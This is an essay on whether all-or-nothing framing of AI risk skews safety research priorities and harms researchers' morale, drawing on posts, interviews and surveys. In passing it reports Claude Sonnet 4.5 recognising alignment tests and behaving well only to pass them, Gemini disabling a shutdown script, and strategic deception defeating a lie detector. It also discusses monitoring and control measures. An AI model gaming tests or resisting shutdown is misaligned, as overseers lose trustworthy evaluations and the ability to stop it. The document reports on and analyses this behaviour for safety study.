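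Even then, the size of the stakes matters. Improving the odds of success from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against adds about four chances in a million. That is negligible for a drone company, and Coral sensibly recommends giving up on what can't be saved. But when the survival of eight billion people is at stake, the same improvement is equivalent to saving 32,000 lives. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities reliably, so this figure shouldn't carry much weight, but it shows that whether a gain counts as "almost nothing" has to depend on what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

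### Playing to your outs

Ladish published *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* within days of Yudkowsky's post, accepting the post's pessimism for the sake of argument and proposing a different way to think about it. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plays for the chance of drawing one. Ladish considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, under a name that will motivate more people.

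Ladish expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and defends working on one of them even if the rest will probably fail. As in the three-condition example, such work can make success a third more likely, even though failure is still far more likely.

Some commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the comparison with cards was dangerous. Nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a card player knows what is in the deck, so people who wrongly believed that one desperate plan was the only way to win might ruin better chances they hadn't noticed. A hundred people each playing for a different out might also get in one another's way. Ladish admitted to knowing of no outs yet, and was working on things a future out might require. Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

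The most useful objection came from a commenter, who noted that a player who seems to be losing may still win because the next few turns are less devastating than expected. In that case, ordinary good play is better than a gamble. The same holds for AI if the bar for success may be lower than it looks, since a desperate gamble can throw away steady progress that would have been enough.

People still use the idea to think about long shots. An August 2026 post that links to Ladish's is about whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction, to help. Work that takes decades to produce results is useless if AGI arrives first, but someone who expects AGI soon could still defend it as an out.

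### "Success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, rejects the pessimism itself. In a 2023 post on "success without dignity", he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising insights. He wrote that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", and that every bit of improvement therefore helps.

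His hope rests on a period in which AI systems are roughly as capable as people. These systems might be only loosely aligned, but fairly simple precautions, such as having some of them watch the others, could be enough to get useful work out of them. A million copies working for three months would do 250,000 years' worth of research, some of it on how to make much stronger systems safe. Humanity would have to manage only the human-level systems on its own, and would then have a great deal of help with the stronger ones.

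Karnofsky discussed three main objections to this picture. AI might move from human level to far beyond it too quickly, human-level AI might already have dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He considered each less than 50% likely, but the combined risk could still be high. If each had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. That is still enough for his argument, because the curve is already fairly steep at 22%.

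He has since become more optimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he stood by the post and put the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless. At those odds, if the same three objections were still the only dangers and were independent and equally likely, each could have only about a 21% chance of being right.

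In the interview he also said he had never understood the view that "a partial victory is worth nothing". He described the logistic success curve as a model in which good work achieves nothing until it passes a critical threshold and suddenly makes everyone safe. That is closer to a simple threshold than to Yudkowsky's curve, on which every step adds something. But Karnofsky suggested that pessimists might expect something like a threshold because they seem to assume that an AI will ruthlessly optimise the world for some goal, so everything depends on that goal being exactly right. He expects AI to be more like people, who have plenty of bad impulses but mostly don't try to take over the world.

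His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a different worry, that the worst of the leading AI systems might determine the outcome. One careful company would then achieve little by becoming more careful. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and a failure by any of them would be fatal. The chance that all ten succeed is 60%. Making one company perfectly safe raises that chance only to 63%, while improving all ten from 95% to 97% raises it to 74%. This supports Karnofsky's answer that a company like Anthropic should develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt.

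He also doubted that a single failure would usually be fatal. If well-behaved AI systems had 90% of the resources, he would expect them to contain the rest, much as the police contain criminals. He accepted that biological weapons might be an exception, and that the argument would be in trouble if the reckless companies were ahead. (His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in a company whose case rests partly on careful developers making a difference.)

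80,000 Hours also asked him about "Less Dignity, More Hope", a private document written around the start of 2025. He thought governments and companies had responded worse than he once hoped, but that the technology had developed in a safer way. By his reckoning, researchers had already had two and a half years to study models capable enough to show early versions of the problem but too weak to take over, whereas some earlier writers had expected AI to race past human intelligence almost as soon as it came close. Companies had also trained the models mostly on short, well-defined tasks, which give an AI little reason to seek power, though he wasn't confident that this would last.

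More time to study such models makes safety work more likely to reach the bar, provided the bar stays still. It may move, because a method that is good enough for one generation of AI may be too weak for the next. Researchers could check by recording how much work it takes to bring each new generation up to the same standard of safety. If that amount stayed roughly constant while the field grew, Karnofsky's view would look right and small improvements would soon add up. If it grew faster than the field, the bar would be moving away, and each improvement would count for less than the one before.

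## Does success-or-doom thinking distort research priorities?

People who think that only one result counts may start to judge every project by whether it could produce that result by itself. A complete theory of alignment or a worldwide halt to AI development would pass this test, but a monitoring tool that catches most bad behaviour or better defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks would not. If many researchers and funders thought this way, projects with little chance of success would get too much money and modest safeguards would get too little.

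Dismissing a safeguard because it could never solve alignment alone is a mistake, even if the outcome really is all or nothing. Suppose the chance of a good future is 50%. A project with a 4% chance of solving alignment completely, and no other benefit, raises it to 52% (0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 50). A safeguard that cannot solve alignment alone but is certain to raise the chance to 52% is worth exactly as much. Giving little weight to fraud or job loss need not involve the same mistake, because someone may do so after judging that such harms are small compared with extinction.

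### When adaptation looked like surrender

Climate campaigners once neglected adaptation, a useful response to climate change, in much this way. For years many of them avoided talking about measures such as sea walls because doing so sounded like giving up on prevention. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness" (quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*). By 2008 he had changed his mind. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

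The Economist compared the environmentalists' old attitude to thinking that putting out a fire on the Titanic was desirable, but that the main thing was to change course. This is threshold framing, since the fire hardly matters if the ship is about to sink.

Still, threshold framing may not be the main reason the climate movement neglected adaptation. Gore dismissed adaptation four years before European ministers declared 2°C a limit. He later said he had worried that it would draw effort away from prevention, and someone who counts every tenth of a degree can have the same worry. The precedent therefore shows that a movement focused on prevention can neglect a useful response, but not that threshold thinking caused the neglect.

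Adaptation remained neglected after Gore changed his mind. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes it as still underfunded and still treated as separate from the real work. Pielke had warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments saw it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. He thought adaptation made sense on its own merits, because cities such as New Orleans and New Delhi have to cope with a variable climate whatever happens to emissions.

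### Adapting to advanced AI

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that people in AI safety may have a similar "flinch", and that technical alignment and governance may overshadow other responses. It points to a proposal by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and two universities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changing which AI capabilities exist and who can use them from adapting society to the capabilities that spread. It compares this to the difference between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

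Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. Society can adapt at three points:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files.
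- **Remedy** reduces the damage from a successful attack. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which ones to trust.

Bernardi and colleagues observe that efforts to manage fairly modest AI systems already rely heavily on adaptation, while efforts to manage more advanced ones mostly focus on modifying capabilities. They don't attribute this difference to success-or-doom thinking, and they don't count the people or money involved.

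They argue for adaptation mainly because AI keeps getting cheaper to develop. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to supervise them all, and any one developer's safeguards protect people less.

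Extinction has no remedy, as someone who expects AI either to go well or to kill everyone can object, but avoidance and defence come earlier. Better protection against engineered diseases would save lives if a terrorist misused AI, and it would also leave a hostile AI with one fewer way to kill people. So even a person who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to want it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that a superintelligence would find another way. That belief about what such an AI could do would justify giving resilience a low priority even for someone who didn't frame the outcome as success or doom.

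Some people who follow alignment closely now worry more about society than about the technology. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes encouraging evidence about models, then says "the worst news" is that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. Its examples of where preparation is lacking include biological and cyber threats, economic disruption and laws to protect democracy.

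### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has held a success-or-doom view for about two decades, and its priorities have changed several times. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out the history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*:

| Period | Main effort |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning |
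| From 2013 | Agent foundations, a theoretical approach to alignment |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for more promising plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications |

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". According to Bourgon, MIRI then turned to policy work because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had become more hopeful about the public. In 2023 an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and the US Senate majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

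The new objective is as demanding as the old one. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, describes it as persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and says that "nothing less than this" will prevent disaster. By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount" of alignment research of its own (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. Most of the research money was for governance, such as how to verify an international agreement.

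Success-or-doom framing can't explain why MIRI changed direction, because the framing stayed the same while the priorities changed. Bourgon's explanation, that MIRI revised its estimates of what might work, fits better. The framing may explain why MIRI has consistently preferred plans that would deal with the whole problem. A complete theory of alignment and a worldwide halt would both do that, as would another idea that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, which is to enhance human intelligence first and let the smarter people work out alignment.

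But MIRI does value partial steps towards its goal. If governments won't agree to a halt, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. Bourgon called this "an important step in the right direction".

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the move. According to a dissent in the update's footnotes, research is MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies than public appeals based on philosophical arguments. One reader of the update feared that MIRI would fail to gain political influence but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". If that happened, MIRI's pessimism would have shifted the priorities of people who don't share its estimates.

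### Does "pivotal act" make people look for heroes?

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have often discussed the need for a "pivotal act", a single action that would end the danger, for example by using an advanced AI to stop anyone else from building a harmful one. In a 2022 debate about the term, one alignment researcher objected that the term artificially separates actions that count from all the others, and so encourages heroic plans such as building tiny robots to destroy the world's AI chips.

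The critic offered a nuclear power plant as a counterexample. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor, but plants don't normally stay safe that way. Engineers intervene at many points and add layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. The critic also thought that one sharp division encourages others. People who sort AI systems into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those that aren't may also sort research tools the same way, and dismiss a tool because it has only worked on weak systems.

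A defender of the term replied that people can't use rules of thumb about complex systems to determine whether AI is an exception. If advanced AI destroys the world by default and there is no gradual way to avoid that, the defender argued, people who rely on these rules will die. The defender also thought that naming specific actions forces people to face trade-offs they can avoid while their plans are vague.

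Another participant gave a better reason to keep something like the idea. Many plans sound helpful but together would not end the danger, even if they all worked. Asking how the danger ends would expose this. The critic agreed that the question was useful and disputed only the assumption that small changes generally don't add up.

UNEP's emissions gap measures how far countries' combined efforts fall short of climate targets, and people don't take it to mean that one country must close the gap alone. People working on AI could likewise ask whether their combined efforts are enough without requiring any single effort to be enough.

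### Planning for easy and hard cases

Researchers who don't know how hard alignment is can spread their work over several possible levels of difficulty. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a well-known chart of these levels, which range from "trivial" to "impossible". Between them are building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP, a hard question in theoretical computer science. Curves on the chart show how likely different groups think each level is.

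Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) turned a similar scale into a plan:

| How hard alignment turns out to be | What Anthropic planned to contribute |
|---|---|
| Easy: existing training methods are largely enough | Make AI useful sooner, and perhaps help governments with social and political risks |
| Middling: a large scientific effort can succeed | Identify the dangers and find safe ways to train powerful AI |
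| Essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and urge the world not to build such AI |

Anthropic took what it called a "portfolio approach" and aimed its research mainly at cases of intermediate difficulty, where it expected technical work to make the most difference. It also warned that the hardest case might look like the easiest one until very powerful systems exist, and promised to act as if it might be in the hardest case until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

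Anthropic's plan includes both a threshold and increments. Each better technique helps if alignment is moderately difficult, but in the hardest case, partial technical progress is useful mainly as evidence that a different response is needed. The plan also suits Anthropic as a company that sells AI, since it argues that serious safety research requires access to the largest models.

The closest thing to an update is *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which Evan Hubinger adapted from an internal document in November 2025. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks today's models are mostly well aligned. In his view, if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can detect, alignment is no harder than building the steam engine. But he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, because the most difficult parts have barely appeared yet.

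For example, companies may soon train AI systems on long tasks such as running a profitable business, which reward a system for gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 20–25%, and he still considers it the most worrying route. He has lowered his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5% for another route, in which a model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict text.

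Hubinger wants more research aimed directly at the hard parts of alignment, such as overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check. He also recommends a second layer of defence called "control", which gains time by making it difficult for a misaligned model to sabotage research. So a researcher can believe that a much harder problem lies ahead and still value safeguards that won't solve it.

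Anthropic's current plans also include some adaptation. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, misuse prevention and policy as well as alignment. In May 2026, Anthropic made "threats and resilience" one of four research areas at its new institute (Anthropic, 2026).

Olah's chart shows how much work alignment needs, but not how many failures people can survive along the way. Early steam boilers exploded often, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Even if alignment were no harder than making boilers safe, it could still end in disaster if the first serious failure killed everyone.

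### Settling for partial understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. Google DeepMind's team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team gave up that goal in favour of partial results that help with specific safety problems.

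The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers then found a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%, so they had made the test informative again without understanding most of the model.

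Disappointment with a more ambitious method also played a part. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity down into separate, understandable concepts. It kept reducing the error in these breakdowns but couldn't say why a smaller error was useful. In practical trials, the team expected detectors built with the method to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The method was still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

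The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a problem on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards safe AGI, and trying the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini model disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish its work or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

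Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, but he had already moved in this direction. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they also use other techniques. Whether that is good enough depends on what the method misses. If it misses concepts at random, it will probably detect a dangerous plan eventually, but a model that hides its plans might keep them where the method can't detect them.

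The team begins its answer to "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but thinks it has a better chance of making AGI go well without pursuing that goal. It doesn't want everyone else to stop, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs.

A commenter on the team's post saw the change as part of a wider retreat, arguing that too many safety researchers have a "marginalist mindset" and no longer aspire to solve misalignment. The commenter accepted that the DeepMind team's work was more principled than much other safety research, but doubted that Newton or Darwin could have found their theories by choosing projects expected to produce results within ten years. Another participant replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from marginal work, and that many people believe such work can greatly reduce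 the risk from AI.

The critics have a point about measurement. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability by practical results, projects that score well survive whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. The DeepMind team recognises a version of this danger in its example of a lie detector that works only when the model openly tells itself to lie. Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but fail against a model that was deceiving people strategically.

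Increment framing can therefore distort research too, by drawing researchers to whatever they can measure. Anthropic's 0% result illustrates this, because a developer who only wanted the rate of misbehaviour to fall would have considered it a success. Asayama and colleagues had the same worry about climate policies that met their numerical targets. The danger is greater in alignment because it has no agreed unit of progress.

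### Framing or belief?

The people behind these decisions mostly explain them by their beliefs about the problem. MIRI lost confidence in technical research, and DeepMind's team found that simple methods beat complicated ones. Plans can also look better or worse because the world has changed. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 essay, notes that some strategies relied on Anthropic having some of the best models, which once seemed doubtful and now looks much more plausible. It adds that improvised, experimental alignment work has gone further than some people expected. People could change their plans for any of these reasons without changing their framing.

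But researchers' stated reasons can't establish whether success-or-doom thinking distorts their priorities, because people may not notice how a framing affects them. Good data on the whole field would help, but little exists. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts research by approach and explains how each is supposed to reduce risk. Such a catalogue can show how researchers divide their efforts, but not why. No known survey has asked researchers both how they picture the outcome and what they work on, in enough detail to separate the effect of framing from that of belief.

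Such a survey would ask researchers how hard alignment is, how likely futures between success and doom are, and how much each kind of work would improve the odds. If they neglected partial safeguards that they rated as more helpful than the projects they chose, framing would be the more likely explanation. The survey would also have to follow the same people for several years, because a single round couldn't show whether their beliefs had shaped their choice of work or the work had shaped their beliefs. Someone who has spent a decade on partial safeguards has a strong motive to believe that they work.

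An experiment could test framing more directly. Researchers and grant-makers could divide a budget between the two projects described earlier, one with a 4% chance of a complete solution and the other with a certain gain of two percentage points. Half would read about the projects in terms of success or doom, and half in terms of reducing risk step by step, with the same numbers in both versions. If the first group gave more to the long shot, the wording would be the cause, because nothing else differed. A second round could offer two projects with equal expected benefits, only one of which produces a score that improves every month, and test whether the second group favours that one.

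## Does success-or-doom thinking damage morale?

Success-or-doom thinking might damage morale by distressing people, by reducing how much they do, or by driving them out of AI safety and putting others off joining. Any of these can happen without the others. A frightened person may work harder than a calm one, and someone who decides the problem is hopeless may leave without being distressed. There is good evidence that many people who think about climate change or AI risk are distressed, but much less evidence that they give up.

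As with research priorities, it is hard to separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the belief behind it. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing their children will be upset however anyone describes the risk. The best-known surveys of morale don't compare people who agree on the odds of disaster but who picture the alternatives differently.

### Climate scientists who expect to miss the target

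In 2024 the Guardian journalist Damian Carrington wrote to every senior author of an IPCC report since 2018 whom he could reach. The news site Common Dreams reports that 383 of the 843 scientists replied. Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* reports that only 6% of those who replied expected the world to stay within 1.5°C, and almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C. Carrington was shaken by their "personal anguish" and said many used words such as "hopeless", "broken" and "scared".

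"Many" doesn't give a percentage, and the 460 who didn't answer may have felt better or worse. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* reported that an earlier survey by the journal *Nature* also found many IPCC authors anxious and expecting catastrophic changes in their lifetimes. So the distress seems real, but a survey of this kind can't show whether the hopeless scientists worked less than their colleagues, and it probably misses anyone who despaired and changed careers.

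People can also expect to miss a target without expecting to fail at everything. Another 2024 survey, of 211 IPCC authors, found that most doubted warming would stay well below 2°C but were more optimistic about reaching net-zero CO2 emissions in the second half of the century (*Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024)). Net zero would roughly stop the warming, at whatever level it had reached. These scientists could therefore expect the world to miss the temperature target and still expect efforts to stop warming to succeed eventually.

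The same survey found that authors with extreme views overestimated how much their colleagues agreed with them. A scientist in despair may therefore believe that most experts feel the same way, which would make the despair harder to overcome.

Alignment researchers are pessimistic about their own field too. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, they generally said current research was not on track to solve alignment and that existing projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. They were good at guessing which technical approaches their colleagues found promising, but they may not be as good at guessing how hopeful their colleagues feel.

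### Do young people who expect doom stop functioning?

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reports a polling company's survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 55.7% said climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed". Three quarters found the future frightening, 39% were hesitant to have children, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

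Respondents who agreed with more of the seven negative statements in the survey were more likely to report harm to their daily lives. The correlation was 0.32, so each measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Gloomy beliefs might cause the harm, people who were already struggling might find gloomy beliefs easier to accept, or something else, such as a flood, might cause both.

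Comparing countries suggests that direct experience of climate change matters a good deal. Young Nigerians were less likely than young Britons to think humanity doomed (42% against 51%), but more likely to report harm to their daily lives (66% against 28%). Hickman and colleagues observe that worry and harm tended to be greater in poorer countries that climate change was already hitting harder.

The survey is good evidence of distress. On a five-point scale, 59% of respondents said they were very or extremely worried about climate change. But the survey used no standard psychological measure of anxiety, so it can't show how severe their distress was compared with other people's. It also isn't evidence about effort, because nobody asked respondents what they did about climate change. Hickman and colleagues note that anxiety can overwhelm people but can also lead them to look for solutions.

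Even if a study found that people who think it is too late take less action, the belief might not be the cause. People who already don't want to do anything may come to believe that nothing can help because it is convenient. To find out which came first, researchers would have to record people's beliefs and then see what the same people did over the following months.

### Are AI safety workers unhappy because of doom?

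The most direct evidence on AI comes from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, discussed with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and most were between 25 and 45. They chose from a list of problems they had experienced in connection with the work, and the median respondent picked six:

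| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52% said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

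Hopelessness and fear of death are at the bottom of the list of complaints, but they should be near the top if expecting doom were the main cause. The most common complaint is being unable to stop working, which doesn't look much like doomism because it is nearly the opposite of giving up. Overwork can still reduce what people achieve over several years, so the harm to effectiveness may be real.

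The survey had only 80 respondents, and they chose whether to take part. Of these, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but allowing for random error alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 56%. People with strong feelings about the subject were probably more likely to answer, and those who had already left the field were probably less likely to hear about the survey.

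The figures also look less unusual beside those for other demanding careers. One reader of the results pointed to a *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. On this view, AI safety has the same long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs as academia, and people in the field prefer to blame their distress on the fate of the world because that is more flattering. Another reader objected that AI safety has much more money than academia, so the subject itself might explain similar levels of distress. But much of that money pays for fellowships lasting a few months, after which people have to apply for something else.

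The framing could still do harm by making bad working conditions easier to justify. One person in the field reported hearing managers defend bad conditions by saying that AI risk is an emergency and there is no time to fix them. If someone burned out in such a job, the direct cause would be overwork, but managers would have used success-or-doom thinking to excuse it.

Individual accounts show how deep the distress can be. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a new parent writes of a baby daughter, "I don't know that she even gets an adolescence." The parent calls the world doomed but still treats what to believe, what to do, where to direct attention and what to feel as separate questions. Another person, who had moved into a career meant to do as much good as possible, described years of being neither productive nor happy. This person carried on because many others were suffering and still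 doing the work, and a survey taken during those years would have counted this as perseverance. The person eventually tried to return to an earlier career working with children.

### Reactions to "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's 2022 post was close to a natural experiment on the effects of blunt pessimism, since thousands of people who cared about AI read it. Readers disagreed sharply about whether "dignity", his name for the log-odds of survival, could keep anyone motivated.

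One reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked for advice on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another called the attitude "tantamount to giving up" and wanted a future worth fighting for. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, also found the phrase depressing. But one reader wrote that the post, together with a report on an unsolved technical problem, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts had it under control. Another agreed and described radically changing direction in life.

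The most careful objection comes from an alignment researcher's essay that accepts Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument. In its analogy, your mother is starving inside a locked vault and you have no skill at breaking in. Someone advises you to look for "dignified" plans, which would work if the door happened to be badly installed, and not to get your hopes up about opening it. The researcher thought it better to look for a plan that gets her out, while remembering that it will probably fail, and thought this search was also more likely to find the dignified plans.

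The worry is that people who aim to improve the odds will settle for too little. The researcher quoted one of Yudkowsky's own older essays, in which he pointed out that anyone who only wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket. Trying is an easy goal to meet, so someone who sets it may stop at the first respectable plan.

In theory the two goals recommend the same actions, since a plan that is more likely to succeed also earns more dignity. They differ in when a person feels entitled to stop looking, which probably varies from person to person. The researcher allowed for this by saying the advice was for people with a similar temperament.

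A defender of the post argued that someone facing a nearly hopeless task can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goal. Changing their psychology is very hard. Deciding that the odds must be better than they look is risky because beliefs are connected, and one comforting error leads to bad predictions elsewhere. Changing the goal from surviving to improving the odds of survival does less damage. The defender wrote that soldiers in a hopeless battle resolve to fight to the last breath rather than tell themselves that a miracle is coming.

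These reactions show that the same pessimistic text can draw one person into the field and demoralize another, but not which happened more often. Readers who quietly lost interest had no reason to comment, and those who announced a new career may not have followed through.

### Does talk of extinction put other people off?

People outside the field may respond differently from those already in it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

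Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only which messages people prefer. The ranking would look the same whether all six themes made people keener to act or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone felt hopeless or did anything afterwards. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to pull the score for mental health well below the average of zero. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, so they had a practical reason to look for the most effective message.

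They explain extinction's poor results partly by citing research that finds people often become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs when reminded of death. They didn't test this explanation, and extinction may have done poorly because it seemed less likely than losing a job. The experiment also compared different topics. To learn whether success-or-doom framing puts people off, researchers would have to describe the same danger, at the same odds, to everyone and tell only some of them that there is no outcome between success and extinction.

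Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people in AI safety are unusually able to think about mass death and remain effective. If so, the field has selected for people whom the message doesn't repel, and surveys of its members will underestimate how much it discourages everyone else.

So far the field has not run short of applicants. According to figures collected by one commenter on Greenberg's survey, MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, recently accepted 4–7% of applicants, and about 80% of its former participants still work in AI safety. These figures count against the idea that pessimism is emptying the field, but they don't show how many suitable people heard that everyone would probably die and decided to do something else.

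### High stakes as a motive

Some people find the stakes exhilarating at first. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, recalled a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because it felt like a chance to work on something important that few others took seriously. Greenberg thought this was common, because special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive and gives people a purpose and a community. Therapists told Rodriguez that the high can later turn into a constant low-level state of emergency, in which people compulsively check the news and feel unable to rest.

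The same belief can therefore draw someone into the field and later wear them out, so treating stress as purely harmful is risky. A campaign that persuaded everyone the stakes were modest would reduce anxiety, but it might also remove many people's reason for changing careers.

Plain pessimism can also be a relief. An essayist in Overland, an Australian literary magazine, describes spending a year reading privately about climate change and growing tired of mainstream climate organisations' bland statements. The essayist found a writer who declared our civilisation already dead "meaningful during a difficult period of my life". Some readers of "Death with Dignity" felt similarly. One compared the experience to falling out of an illusion and noticing the ground underfoot, which the reader found a more joyful and creative place to be.

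### Should anyone soften the message?

If a message is true, its effect on morale is a poor reason to change it. People use their beliefs about the future to decide whether to have children, how much to save and what work to do, and a comforting falsehood would mislead them in all of these decisions. One reader of Yudkowsky's post put the chance of success at about 30%, far higher than Yudkowsky did, but still approved of the post because a field can only correct its views if people state them openly. Another expected the post to cause psychological harm but didn't think Yudkowsky should have kept quiet.

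This principle gives different results for climate and AI. Hannah Ritchie, in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, responded to the ten-country survey by calling for a change in what people tell the young. That needn't mean playing down the danger. Climate scientists expect great harm from the 2.6°C of warming that current policies would bring, but they don't expect it to wipe out humanity, so telling a teenager that humanity isn't doomed corrects a mistake. There is no comparable agreement about AI, so a campaigner who told worried people that the future would probably turn out somewhere between success and doom would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

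Speakers can still choose which true statement to make. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival can say "we will probably all die" or "if we double the odds, the chance of survival rises to a third". Morale is a good reason to prefer the second, provided the speaker doesn't hide the first from anyone who asks.

### What might help?

Most proposed remedies for despair give people something they can achieve even if the world is lost. Dignity points, for example, are a graded goal. Research on missed goals offers some support for this approach, since people were more willing to resume a goal when it had been a range, but the research did not study people trying to prevent extinction.

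*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* recommends judging work by its expected value instead. The essay argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, a small chance of a future spread across the stars is worth so much that trying hard is like saving a whole planet's civilisation. Gloomy feelings are useful only when they concern something a person can change. The essay therefore advises people to let themselves feel bad news and then go back to choosing the most useful action.

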